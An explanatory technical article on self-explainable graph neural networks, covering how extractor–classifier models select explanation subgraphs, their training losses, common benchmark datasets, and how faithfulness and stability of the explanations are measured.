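# Subgraph explanations in graph neural networks: faithfulness and stability

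## Graph neural networks that predict from a selected subgraph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph in which the atoms are nodes, the bonds are edges, and an atom's features record which element it is. In graph classification, the network assigns one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in DNA.

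An ordinary GNN outputs only a label, while self-explainable GNNs (also called "self-interpretable" or "interpretable") also output a reason for it. They first select a small part of the input graph, the explanation subgraph, and then predict the label from that part. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that subgraph as the reason for the label.

Chemists often find the reason for a prediction more useful than the predicted label. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of functional groups, small clusters of atoms that give a molecule many of its properties. A hydroxy group (-OH) often makes a molecule soluble in water, and a chemist who learns which group drives a property knows what to try next. If the model highlights the wrong group, chemists spend time on the wrong molecules.

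Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, list power grid analysis, health forecasts and drug discovery among the high-risk uses for these models. They warn that an explanation can conceal a model's use of protected attributes such as ethnicity. For example, an auditor checking whether a lending model uses ethnicity might approve it because its explanations contain only income and repayment history, even though the model does use ethnicity.

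### Message passing

A GNN computes a vector for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round a node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, adds or averages them, and combines the result with its own vector. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, split the round into three operations: message, aggregate and update. In one line,

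h(v) ← q( h(v), { h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

where h(v) is the vector of node v and q is a small neural network, the same one for every node.

Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with a single number each: A has 1, B has 2 and C has 4. Let q be plain addition, so that a node's new value is its own value plus those of its neighbours. All nodes update at once, from the old values:

- A becomes 1 + 2 = 3
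- B becomes 2 + 1 + 4 = 7
- C becomes 4 + 2 = 6

After one round, nothing from C has reached A. In a second round, A becomes 3 + 7 = 10, which includes C's original 4 because B passed it on. Each extra round lets a node receive information from one edge further away. To classify the graph, the network pools the node vectors into one vector (here 3 + 7 + 6 = 16 after one round) and passes it to its last layers, which output the label.

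Deleting an edge changes the outcome. Without B–C, one round gives 3, 3 and 4, and the sum falls from 16 to 10. Edges affect the outcome even when the features carry no information. If all three nodes start at 1, one round on the full graph gives 2, 3 and 2, which is one plus each node's number of neighbours. The network can therefore detect a graph's structure from its edges alone.

The example also shows why it is hard to attribute a prediction to one part of a graph. After two rounds, the value at A mixes information from all three nodes, so a score that a model computes from A's vector depends partly on the other two nodes.

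### The extractor and the classifier

Azzolin and colleagues write the design of a self-explainable GNN as

f(G) = g( e(G) )

The extractor e takes the input graph G and returns a subgraph R, the explanation. The classifier g takes R and returns the label. The complement is everything in G outside R.

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, describe how a typical model does this:

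1. A GNN encoder runs message passing on the whole input graph and produces a vector for each node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and outputs a score between 0 and 1. (Some models score nodes instead.)
3. The scores become a mask on the graph. A soft mask multiplies each edge by its score, while a hard mask keeps some edges and drops the others.
4. The encoder runs again, this time on the masked graph. The model pools the node vectors and the classifier outputs the label.

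In GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), which Miao and colleagues introduced, the same encoder performs steps 1 and 4. The extractor and classifier train together, under a loss that rewards correct labels and, in most designs, penalises a large or informative mask. Some models depart from this recipe, such as CAL, which tries to separate causal structure from correlation. Tai and colleagues point out that CAL computes its final prediction from the full graph.

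The design is attractive because if the classifier receives only R, the model made its prediction from R, and R is therefore the reason for the label. The rest of the graph can then affect the label only through the choice of R, which the extractor makes after reading the whole graph in step 1. But a soft mask in step 3 may reduce the complement's weight without removing it. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested whether such models keep their implicit guarantee, and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

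A post hoc explainer, by contrast, starts with a GNN already trained on whole graphs and searches for a subgraph that accounts for its prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains a second network to score edges so that the frozen GNN still gives its original label when fed a graph sampled from those scores. The GNN computed that label from the whole graph, so the subgraph is a hypothesis about the model rather than a step in its computation.

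Miao and colleagues object that a GNN trained on whole graphs may make wrong predictions on a fragment, which then misleads the search. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared its edge scores with the correct subgraph. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic data set, PGExplainer averaged 84.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 9.1, while GSAT, which has built-in explanations, averaged 98.7 with a deviation of 0.6. But two other models with built-in explanations varied more than PGExplainer. DIR averaged 82.8 with a deviation of 11.0, and IB-subgraph averaged 86.1 with a deviation of 28.4. Building the explanation into the model is evidently not enough to make the explanation reliable.

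### The test data

Most experiments on these models use the same few data sets, which differ in whether the correct subgraph is known and, if so, how.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Known correct subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | House or cycle | Yes, the attached shape |
| Spurious-Motif | Which of three shapes | Yes, the attached shape |
| Benzene | Benzene ring or none | Yes, if the molecule has a ring |
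| MUTAG, Mutagenicity | Mutagenic or not | Marked, but disputed |
| MNIST-75sp | Which handwritten digit | By convention, the digit's pixels |
| Graph-SST2 | Positive or negative sentence | No |

BA-2Motifs comes from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Each graph starts as a random Barabási–Albert graph, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The generator attaches a motif to it, either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label. The paper reports 800 graphs in its text but 1,000 in its table. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses 1,000, half per class, and sets every node's initial value to 1, so only the edges carry information. The graphs have 25 nodes on average, five of them in the motif.

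*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 graphs, each of which joins a base (tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif (cycle, house or crane). Only the motif determines the label, but in the training graphs the base correlates with the label, to a degree set by a parameter b. A model can therefore do well in training by recognising the base. In experiments by Miao and colleagues with b = 0.5, GIN, a standard GNN, classified only 39.9 per cent of test graphs correctly on this three-class task.

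Real molecules can have equally clear answers if the label follows from a rule. *NICE* (2026) describes the Benzene dataset as 12,000 molecules from the ZINC15 database, labeled by whether they have at least one benzene ring. Each benzene ring counts as a valid explanation. For molecules without one, the correct answer is what *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) calls a null explanation, in which no node or edge matters more than the others.

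Two mutagenicity datasets are called MUTAG in the literature. The original MUTAG has about 200 molecules. Mutagenicity has 4,337, but *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* and some later papers also call it MUTAG. It therefore helps to check the number of molecules before comparing two results "on MUTAG".

In the larger collection, the subgraphs usually treated as correct are the nitro group (NO2) and the amino group (NH2) in mutagenic molecules. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) gives good reasons to doubt them. NH2 becomes fully mutagenic only after activation by enzymes, which the studies behind the data left out, so it has little bearing on the label. A benzene ring with NO2 discriminates between the classes, but it occurs in only 448 of the 2,401 mutagens, and also in 83 of the 1,936 other molecules. A rule that calls a molecule mutagenic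 exactly when it contains this group would be right for 2,301 of 4,337 molecules, or 53 per cent, while calling every molecule mutagenic would be right for 55 per cent. A model that does well on the full collection must therefore be using more than this group.

Researchers have dealt with this by excluding some molecules. According to *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, the PGExplainer experiments dropped mutagens that had neither group, and the 2022 paper itself keeps only the 2,301 molecules that fit the benzene–NO2 rule. This makes the marked subgraphs more accurate by discarding the cases in which they fail. The filtered data are reasonable for testing an explainer, but they are a poor guide to what makes molecules mutagenic.

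MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness. Miao and colleagues treat the nodes with nonzero pixel values, in effect the ink, as the correct subgraph, but Proszewska and colleagues list the dataset among those with no available correct explanation. The latter view seems safer, since telling a 3 from an 8 also depends on where there is no ink.

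Each graph in Graph-SST2 is a sentence with words as nodes, labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, converted text into graphs so that people could understand the explanations without knowing chemistry. But nobody has marked which words a correct explanation should select, and a reader's impression of a few examples is weak evidence.

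### Faithful, plausible and stable

An explanation subgraph is faithful if it shows what the model relies on, plausible if it matches what people marked as correct, and stable if it is selected again when it should be. A subgraph can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

A model trained on Spurious-Motif may learn to recognise ladders when it should recognise houses. A faithful subgraph for this model contains the ladder, so it scores badly against the marked house even though the fault is in the model. It would be worse if the subgraph showed the house while the model relied on the ladder, because the explanation would score well and the model's fault would be harder to notice.

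Agarwal and colleagues make the general point that several patterns may lead to the right label, and a trained model may use only one of them, or something else entirely. Proszewska and colleagues reply, in effect, that the two properties should coincide when an explicit rule generates the labels and the model has recovered that rule. This is true, but high accuracy does not prove that a model has recovered the rule. On BA-2Motifs, a model could learn to detect the house and label every other graph "cycle". It would classify every graph correctly without using the marked cycle.

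Stability covers three separate properties. Retraining stability means that models trained from different random seeds select the same subgraph for the same input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that they often do not. Self-consistency means that a model given its own explanation subgraph as input selects that subgraph again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) closely link this property to faithfulness in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. Input stability means that the explanation stays similar after slight changes to a few features or edges that leave the prediction the same.

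All three checks need a number for how similar two subgraphs are. A common one is the Jaccard overlap, the count of edges in both sets divided by the count of edges in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J runs from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical sets. Suppose one training run selects the six edges of a house, and another selects four of those six plus two edges from the random background. The two selections share four of eight distinct edges, so J = 0.5, although each contains two thirds of the other's edges. Agarwal and colleagues use the same index for plausibility, comparing the selected edges with the marked subgraph and taking the best match if a graph has several valid answers.

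The Jaccard index applies to sets, so a soft mask needs a cutoff first. Without a cutoff, one can compare the scores directly, for instance by their mean absolute difference. A Jaccard value is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the subgraphs. Two random selections that each keep half the edges of a large graph have an index of about 0.33, and two that each keep a tenth have an index of about 0.05. A value of 0.4 is therefore close to chance for subgraphs that keep half the edges and far above chance for those that keep a tenth.

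## How the model learns which edges to keep

The extractor gives every edge a score, but these scores are meaningless at the start of training. Training doesn't use the marked subgraphs, so the model learns which edges to score highly only through the loss. Interpreting a high score therefore requires knowing what it is computed from and what the loss rewards.

### From node vectors to edge scores

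For an edge between nodes i and j, the extractor takes the two node vectors from message passing, joins them end to end and feeds them to a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with a single output. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1:

m(i, j) = σ( MLP( [h(i); h(j)] ) )

The sigmoid turns outputs of −2, 0 and 2 into scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. In the experiments of Tai and colleagues, the encoder runs two rounds of message passing and the MLP has three layers. For molecules and MNIST-75sp, Miao and colleagues score nodes instead of edges, and keep an edge only if both its nodes are kept. If each node has a 0.8 probability of being kept, the edge has a probability of 0.64.

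When the extractor scores an edge, the vectors of its two nodes already contain information from the surrounding graph. In the row A–B–C, A has 3 and B has 7 after one round, and the extractor scores the edge A–B from those two numbers. If C had started at 10 instead of 4, B would have 13, and A–B could get a different score even though A and B started with the same values. An edge beside a house motif may therefore score highly because the house is nearby, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the edge is part of the house.

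The extractor often needs this context. In BA-2Motifs every node starts with the same value, so an extractor that read only the raw features would give every edge the same score. GISST (2020) reads only the raw features. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) left GISST out of two synthetic tests because the model could not extract meaningful explanations there. The paper's own model, SMGNN (Simple Modular GNN), combines GISST's loss with the kind of extractor that GSAT uses.

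During training, many of these models treat the score as the probability of keeping the edge and draw a random value on each pass. They usually draw it with the Gumbel–sigmoid trick, which adds random noise to the MLP's output before the sigmoid. The sampled value then changes smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can use the effect of a slightly higher score on the loss. A coin flip would prevent this because its result jumps between 0 and 1. For example, an edge with a score of 0.7 has an MLP output of about 0.85. Its sampled value is 0.21 with noise of −2.2 and 0.95 with noise of +2.2. After training, the model drops the noise and uses the score.

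### One objective, several penalties

Tai and colleagues write the aim that these models share as

maximise I(R; Y) − β · C(R)

where R is the explanation subgraph, Y the label, C the conciseness penalty and β its weight. I(R; Y) is the mutual information between R and Y, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The two classes of BA-2Motifs are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information. A subgraph that always reveals the motif has a mutual information of one bit with the label, while a few random background edges have close to none.

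Nobody can compute I(R; Y) exactly on real data, so the models instead train a classifier on R and minimise its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. That loss is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 0.5. Miao and colleagues show that the average log-probability plus a constant never exceeds I(R; Y), so reducing the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

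What mainly separates the designs is C. The simplest choice is to leave it out, as in GAT (graph attention network, 2018), which trains on the classification loss alone:

L = CE(Y | R)

Here CE(Y | R) is the cross-entropy of a classifier that sees R. Under this loss an edge's score falls only if a lower score helps classification, so a harmless edge can stay near 1. When Tai and colleagues ran GAT on Mutagenicity, the average edge score was 0.89. The scores still ranked edges well, with an ROC AUC of 91.7 per cent against the marked groups, but a reader who took "score above 0.5" to mean "part of the reason" would have highlighted most of the molecule.

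SMGNN adds a size penalty, the sum of the scores divided by the number of edges:

L = CE(Y | R) + β · Σ m(i, j) / |E|

Suppose a graph has 30 edges, six of which form a house. A mask with 1 on the house and 0 elsewhere has a penalty of 0.2, and a mask of all ones has a penalty of 1. Reducing any edge's score by 0.1 lowers the penalty by the same amount, whether the score started at 0.9 or 0.1. An edge keeps a high score only if reducing it would raise the classification loss by more than it lowers the penalty. On Mutagenicity, the average score was 0.20 and the AUC was 98.1.

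The trained version of SMGNN includes steps that this formula omits. Azzolin and colleagues start the penalty only after ten epochs (passes through the training data), and they raise the scores if a batch's average gets too close to zero, where learning would stall. They also add an entropy term to drive each score towards 0 or 1. The formula they print for this term in GISST has its minimum at 0.5 and would drive scores there instead, so the sign is presumably wrong.

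A low score does not prove that the classifier ignores the edge. SMGNN trains its extractor and classifier jointly, so if the extractor scales a message down to a tenth, the classifier can in principle learn weights ten times as large to compensate. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a post hoc method for knowledge graphs, also penalises size and entropy, but it keeps the explained model frozen because a model trained jointly with the mask could learn to rely on edges with low mask values.

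### The GSAT penalty

Miao and colleagues wanted to avoid a size limit because the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to large pieces such as C10H9, and a molecule may have several relevant groups in different places. They therefore took the penalty C from the information bottleneck, a principle from around 2000 that says a representation should keep what predicts the label and as little else about the input as possible. C is then I(R; G), the information that the subgraph carries about the whole input graph.

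This quantity is also out of reach, so Miao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They compare the extractor's edge probabilities with a reference that keeps every edge with the same probability r, whatever the graph. The distance between the two is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Because GSAT samples each edge independently, the divergence splits into a sum over edges. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

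L = CE(Y | R) + β · Σ [ p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − r) ) ]

where p is the edge's score. With natural logarithms, the bracket has these values:

| Edge score p | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

At r = 0.7, the penalty for an edge that the model always keeps is 1 × log(1 / 0.7) + 0 = 0.36. The penalty for an edge that it always removes is more than three times as large, at 0 + 1 × log(1 / 0.3) = 1.20. An edge with no bearing on the label settles at a 0.7 probability of being kept, where the penalty is zero, rather than at 0.

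On the 30-edge graph, a mask with 1 on the six house edges and 0.7 on the other 24 has a total GSAT penalty of 2.1, while the clean mask, with 1 on the house and 0 elsewhere, has a total of 31. SMGNN's penalty is lower for the clean mask, at 0.2 compared with 0.76. When Tai and colleagues ran both GSAT and GAT on BA-2Motifs, GSAT's average score was 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of GAT, which has no penalty. GSAT's explanation consists of the edges whose scores rise towards 1, so a reader has to rank the edges, and an edge at 0.7 may be background.

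Miao and colleagues set r to 0.7 by default and to 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and Mutag. During training, r starts at 0.9, which leaves most of the graph visible to the classifier, and falls by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches its final value. They found that results were generally robust for r between 0.5 and 0.9, and often worse or more variable near 0. They set β to 1 / |E|, which turns the sum into an average over edges.

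The penalty makes sense only together with random sampling. The classifier cannot depend on an edge that appears in 70 per cent of passes regardless of the graph, whereas if the model multiplies the edge by a constant 0.7, the classifier still receives its message, only weaker. An ablation on Spurious-Motif with b = 0.5 fits this account. The full model's explanation AUC of 79.8 per cent fell to 66.0 without the penalty and to 59.6 without the sampling. Removing both gave 63.4, so the penalty without sampling was, if anything, worse than neither, though results varied widely between runs.

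Miao and colleagues also prove that a subgraph maximises the bottleneck objective, for β between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold. The subgraph must determine the label, apart from independent noise, and the noise-free label must determine the subgraph. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus two non-negative quantities: the label information missing from R, and the information in R that goes beyond the label. Both are zero when R is this subgraph.

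But the theorem does not guarantee that this subgraph is the only optimum. In BA-2Motifs, an extractor could select just the triangle of each house and the full ring of each cycle. The triangle would still reveal the label, and the label would still determine the selected shape, so both quantities would again be zero. The objective therefore gives the triangle and the whole house the same score. The condition that the label determines the subgraph is also hard to meet for molecules, where different groups can produce the same property.

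### Losses that change the background

A penalty on the mask's size or information content does not distinguish edges that cause the label from edges that merely correlate with it. Three designs from 2022 address this by treating the rest of the graph as background and training the model to predict correctly when that background changes.

CAL (Causal Attention Learning) has three classifiers, one for each term of its loss:

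L = CE(Y | R) + β · KL( P(Y | C) ‖ uniform ) + γ · CE(Y | R ∪ C′)

C is now the complement, and C′ is a complement that the model has altered, for instance by substituting internal vectors from another graph in the batch. The first term trains the model to predict the label from R. The second trains it to favor no class when it predicts from C. With two classes, this term is 0 for an even split and 0.37 for a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1. The third trains the model to predict the correct label even when R is combined with C′.

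The second term does not reliably guard against evidence left outside the explanation. It trains the complement's classifier as well as the mask, and that classifier's only task is to output an even split. If the classifier learns to do this for every input, the term is zero however much evidence the complement contains. The third term is harder to satisfy this way because its classifier must also predict the correct labels. Neither term limits the explanation's size, and an edge that doesn't influence any of the three classifiers can have any score.

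DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales) repeatedly splits graphs into an explanation and a background, and recombines the pieces. Let L(s) be the classification loss when background s replaces the original one. DIR minimises

mean of L(s) + λ · variance of L(s)

over the backgrounds. The variance term penalises a model that does well with some backgrounds and badly with others. DIR has no size penalty because its extractor keeps a fixed share of the graph.

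However, the backgrounds come from the model's own split, and a wrong split can pass the variance test. Suppose that on Spurious-Motif the extractor selects the ladder and treats the house as background. Swapping houses for cranes does not affect a classifier that uses only ladders, so its loss is the same for every background and the variance is zero. The correct split has an advantage only in mean loss, because the motif always predicts the label and the base only sometimes does. As b rises, the base becomes a better predictor and this advantage shrinks. This may help explain why Miao and colleagues found that DIR's explanation AUC was 78.2 per cent at b = 0.5 but 49.1 per cent, about chance, at b = 0.9. They also found that the published penalty weight did not work well in their setting, and searched over eight values from 10 to one millionth.

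CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph Learning) compares explanations between graphs. In its basic form the loss is

L = CE(Y | R) − α · log [ e^s(R, R⁺) / ( e^s(R, R⁺) + Σ e^s(R, R⁻) ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two subgraphs' vectors, R⁺ comes from another graph with the same label, and each R⁻ comes from a graph with a different label. The second term pulls explanations together within a class and pushes them apart between classes. A ladder that usually accompanies the house label partly satisfies it too, so CIGA depends on the shortcut being less consistent than the motif.

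### What the losses leave undetermined

None of these six losses contains a term for faithfulness or stability. GSAT, CAL and DIR come close to testing sufficiency because they vary the complement during training, GSAT by sampling and the other two by swapping. But their losses compare the new prediction with the correct label, whereas a test of sufficiency compares it with the model's earlier prediction. The difference matters most when the model is wrong, because training then pushes it towards the correct label, while a faithful explanation has to account for the wrong prediction.

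The training objectives do even less to encourage stability. They have no term that compares the masks from two training runs, reruns the extractor on its own explanation, or checks whether a slightly altered graph gets a similar mask. CIGA compares explanations of different graphs, which does not test stability in any of these ways. Tai and colleagues describe the training objectives as misaligned with criteria such as faithfulness, and they address this by fine-tuning the model with an added self-consistency term.

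Even a perfectly trained model can have several equally good explanations. Azzolin and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the classifier is always right and every score is either 0 or 1 under a size penalty, or either r or 1 under GSAT's. Both penalties then add a fixed amount to the loss for each selected edge, and the loss is lowest exactly when R is a smallest subgraph that preserves the label.

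More than one subgraph may minimize the loss. Biphenyl, for example, consists of two benzene rings joined by a single bond. If the task is to detect a benzene ring, either ring is enough and both have six edges, so the loss is the same whichever one the extractor selects. The random seed may determine which one that is. The selected ring is also unnecessary, since the prediction would stay the same without it.

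Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT, CAL and SMGNN can reach the lowest possible loss by selecting a subgraph that contains no evidence for the label. The selected subgraph can be a single node that occurs in every graph and serves only as a code for the label. Their proof does not cover DIR, because DIR keeps a fixed share of each graph's edges.

Researchers must also choose β, and they often do so by validation accuracy. When Tai and colleagues varied β for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, accuracy stayed at around 95 to 97 per cent under the weaker penalties, fell to about 93 at β = 0.5, and dropped to 81 at β = 1. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one mask to another under the weaker penalties. The same β also applies to every graph, although the relevant part can make up very different shares of the edges. If the penalty is too weak for a given graph, the extractor can give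 importance to irrelevant features, as Tai and colleagues observed, and the classification loss does nothing to remove them.

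## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

None of the training losses tests faithfulness, so researchers measure it after training. They change part of a graph, run the trained model again and record how far the prediction moves. If the explanation subgraph is the reason for the prediction, changing it should have a large effect and changing the rest of the graph should have none. But there are many ways to change a graph and several ways to compare two predictions. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that seven existing measures fit one formula, and that the same subgraph can score well on one measure and badly on another.

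### Sufficiency and necessity as averages

Let f(G) be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels of graph G, and let d be a distance between two such sets of probabilities. For an explanation subgraph R, the definitions are

Suf(R) = E[ d( f(G), f(G′) ) ], where G′ keeps R and changes the complement

Nec(R) = E[ d( f(G), f(G′) ) ], where G′ keeps the complement and changes R

E is the average over changed graphs G′, drawn from a distribution that sets which changes are allowed and how often each occurs. A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, which is confusing, so Azzolin and colleagues rescale Suf to exp(−Suf) and Nec to 1 − exp(−Nec), which makes higher values better for both.

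Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic. Three random deletions from the complement leave that probability at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If d is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over both labels, the distances are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average of 0.27 gives a rescaled sufficiency of 0.77. Three deletions from R lower the probability to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an average distance of 1.2 and a rescaled necessity of 0.70.

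The combined faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two rescaled values, 2ab / (a + b), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. This matters because sufficiency is easy to achieve. The whole graph, for instance, is perfectly sufficient because it has no complement to change. The L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is at most 2, so rescaled necessity cannot exceed 0.86 and faithfulness cannot exceed 0.93.

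In their experiments, Azzolin and colleagues draw eight changed graphs for each explanation and average over 800 inputs. Most of the models output soft masks, so the researchers cut each mask to its top 30, 60 and 90 per cent of edges and report the best of the three scores. A published faithfulness score can therefore belong to a subgraph that keeps 90 per cent of the graph's edges.

The seven older measures differ in the allowed changes and in d:

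| Measure | Estimates | Change to the graph | Comparison of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unf (unfaithfulness) | Sufficiency | Zeros for all features in the complement | All label probabilities, by KL divergence |
| Fid− (fidelity minus) | Sufficiency | Deletion of the whole complement | Probability of the predicted label |
| RFid− (robust fidelity minus) | Sufficiency | Deletion of random edges in the complement | Probability of the predicted label |
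| PS (probability of sufficiency) | Sufficiency | Scaling of the complement by its scores | Same label or not |
| Fid+ (fidelity plus) | Necessity | Deletion of the whole explanation | Probability of the predicted label |
| RFid+ (robust fidelity plus) | Necessity | Deletion of random edges in the explanation | Probability of the predicted label |
| PN (probability of necessity) | Necessity | Scaling of the explanation by its scores | Same label or not |

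Low values are good for Unf, Fid− and RFid−, and high values are good for Fid+ and RFid+. These names are the usual ones, but *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (2026) uses "Fidelity+" for sufficiency and "Fidelity−" for necessity, so readers have to check the formula before comparing numbers. Combined scores also vary. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses an older "characterization score", a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−.

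Some versions also compare predictions with the true label. Christiansen and colleagues record whether the model was right before and after the change, and take the difference. With two classes, this difference shows whether the prediction changed, but with three it can miss a change. For example, a model might wrongly call a house graph "cycle" and then, after a deletion, wrongly call it "crane". The recorded difference is zero because the model was wrong both times. Since a faithful explanation has to account for wrong predictions too, the predicted label is the better reference.

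### The allowed changes affect the ranking

Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing the perturbations can move a score by the entire range of d. Their proof starts with an explanation R that is perfectly sufficient when the test only deletes edges from its complement. If another graph contains R but gets the opposite prediction, a test that draws only that graph gives R the worst possible score. They point out that a bank could choose settings that certify its loan explanations as faithful, and that customers could not interpret the certificate without knowing those settings.

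The scores below show how much this matters in practice. They are sufficiency scores for three models on Motif2, a synthetic data set built like Spurious-Motif, averaged over five seeds and multiplied by 100. The models were GSAT, CIGA and LECI, which was designed to keep working when the background changes. One test swapped the complement for that of another graph and also deleted random edges, while the other only deleted edges. Both tests used graphs with the bases from training and graphs with a new kind of base.

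| Model | Swaps and deletions, known bases | Deletions only, known bases | Swaps and deletions, new bases | Deletions only, new bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

On known bases, LECI comes first if the test includes swaps and GSAT comes first if it does not. On new bases, the order of CIGA and LECI also depends on whether swaps are included. These reversals rest on gaps of two or three points, with standard deviations of up to nine, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair of models. On two other data sets, the order was the same under both tests. The effect on the scores themselves is more dependable, because deletion alone gave the higher score in all six comparisons. On CMNIST, a data set of coloured digits, CIGA scored 30 with swaps and 43 without them, so two papers could report different scores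 for the same model and both be correct.

The choice of distance d matters in a similar way. Suppose a model with three classes gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and changing the input makes them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Fid− is 0, because the probability of the predicted label is still 0.6, but the L1 distance is 0.8 and the KL divergence is infinite.

Deleting an edge can mean removing it from the graph or keeping it and setting its message to zero, and the two can give different results. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its three neighbours. If a test removes the edges that carry 6 and 9, the average is 3. If the test keeps the edges but sets those messages to zero, the node averages 3, 0 and 0, which gives 1. A node that adds up its messages gets 3 either way.

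Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, measured the consequences for post hoc explanations. They ranked the edges of each graph twice, once for each kind of removal, and then scored both rankings under both kinds. They tested 11 combinations of a data set with either a GCN, which weights messages by the number of neighbours, or a GATv2, which weights them by attention. In 10 of the 11, the advantage of one ranking over the other depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. In nine further combinations with GIN, which adds its messages, the two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts.

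The same ambiguity affects self-explainable GNNs. A soft mask that multiplies messages works like silencing. But if the classifier is a GCN, a test that deletes edges also changes the weights on the remaining messages, so it measures an effect that the mask did not have.

Azzolin and colleagues advise choosing the test according to what is at stake. An explanation that is strictly sufficient against every possible change to the complement is also strictly sufficient against deletions, but the reverse does not hold. The wider set of changes makes sense for a loan decision, where someone may try to game the system. Deletions may be enough where only small disturbances are likely.

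### Necessity scores that overlook redundant edges

Large explanations tend to have good sufficiency, and necessity is supposed to balance this by falling as redundant edges accumulate. For Fid+, PN and RFid+ it does not fall, and Azzolin and colleagues show why with a row of nodes:

u1 ← u2 ← u3 ← … ← un

The model predicts a label for u1 after one round of message passing, so only the message from u2 can matter. One explanation might contain just the edge from u2 to u1, and another might contain every edge in the row. Fid+ deletes the explanation, which leaves u1 without any message in both cases, so the prediction and the score are the same. PN behaves the same way when the scores are all 0 or 1. RFid+ deletes each edge of the explanation independently, with probability 0.3, for example. The edge from u2 is then deleted in 30 per cent of draws, however many edges the explanation has.

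Their remedy is to delete a fixed number b of edges from the explanation, chosen at random. If an explanation of size |R| contains r edges that matter, the probability of hitting at least one of them is

1 − C(|R| − r, b) / C(|R|, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. Take a house with six edges and let b be 2. If the explanation is exactly the house, the deletions always hit it. If the explanation has six redundant edges as well, they hit the house 77 per cent of the time, and with 18 redundant edges 45 per cent. RFid+ with a deletion probability of 0.3 hits the house 88 per cent of the time in all three cases.

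The number b must not depend on the explanation, or the flaw returns. It should not depend on the individual graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and the test deletes from it a number of edges equal to 10 per cent of the graph's total. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one edge, which is the important one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so it always deletes the important one, although the explanation is the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the data set.

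They tested this with GSAT on Motif2 by comparing masks that kept the top 30 per cent of edges with masks that kept the top 90 per cent. With the larger masks, RFid+ improved slightly, from 18 to 21, even though the explanation was three times as large, while the corrected necessity score fell from 54 to 34. The same pattern appeared with LECI and on a set of molecules.

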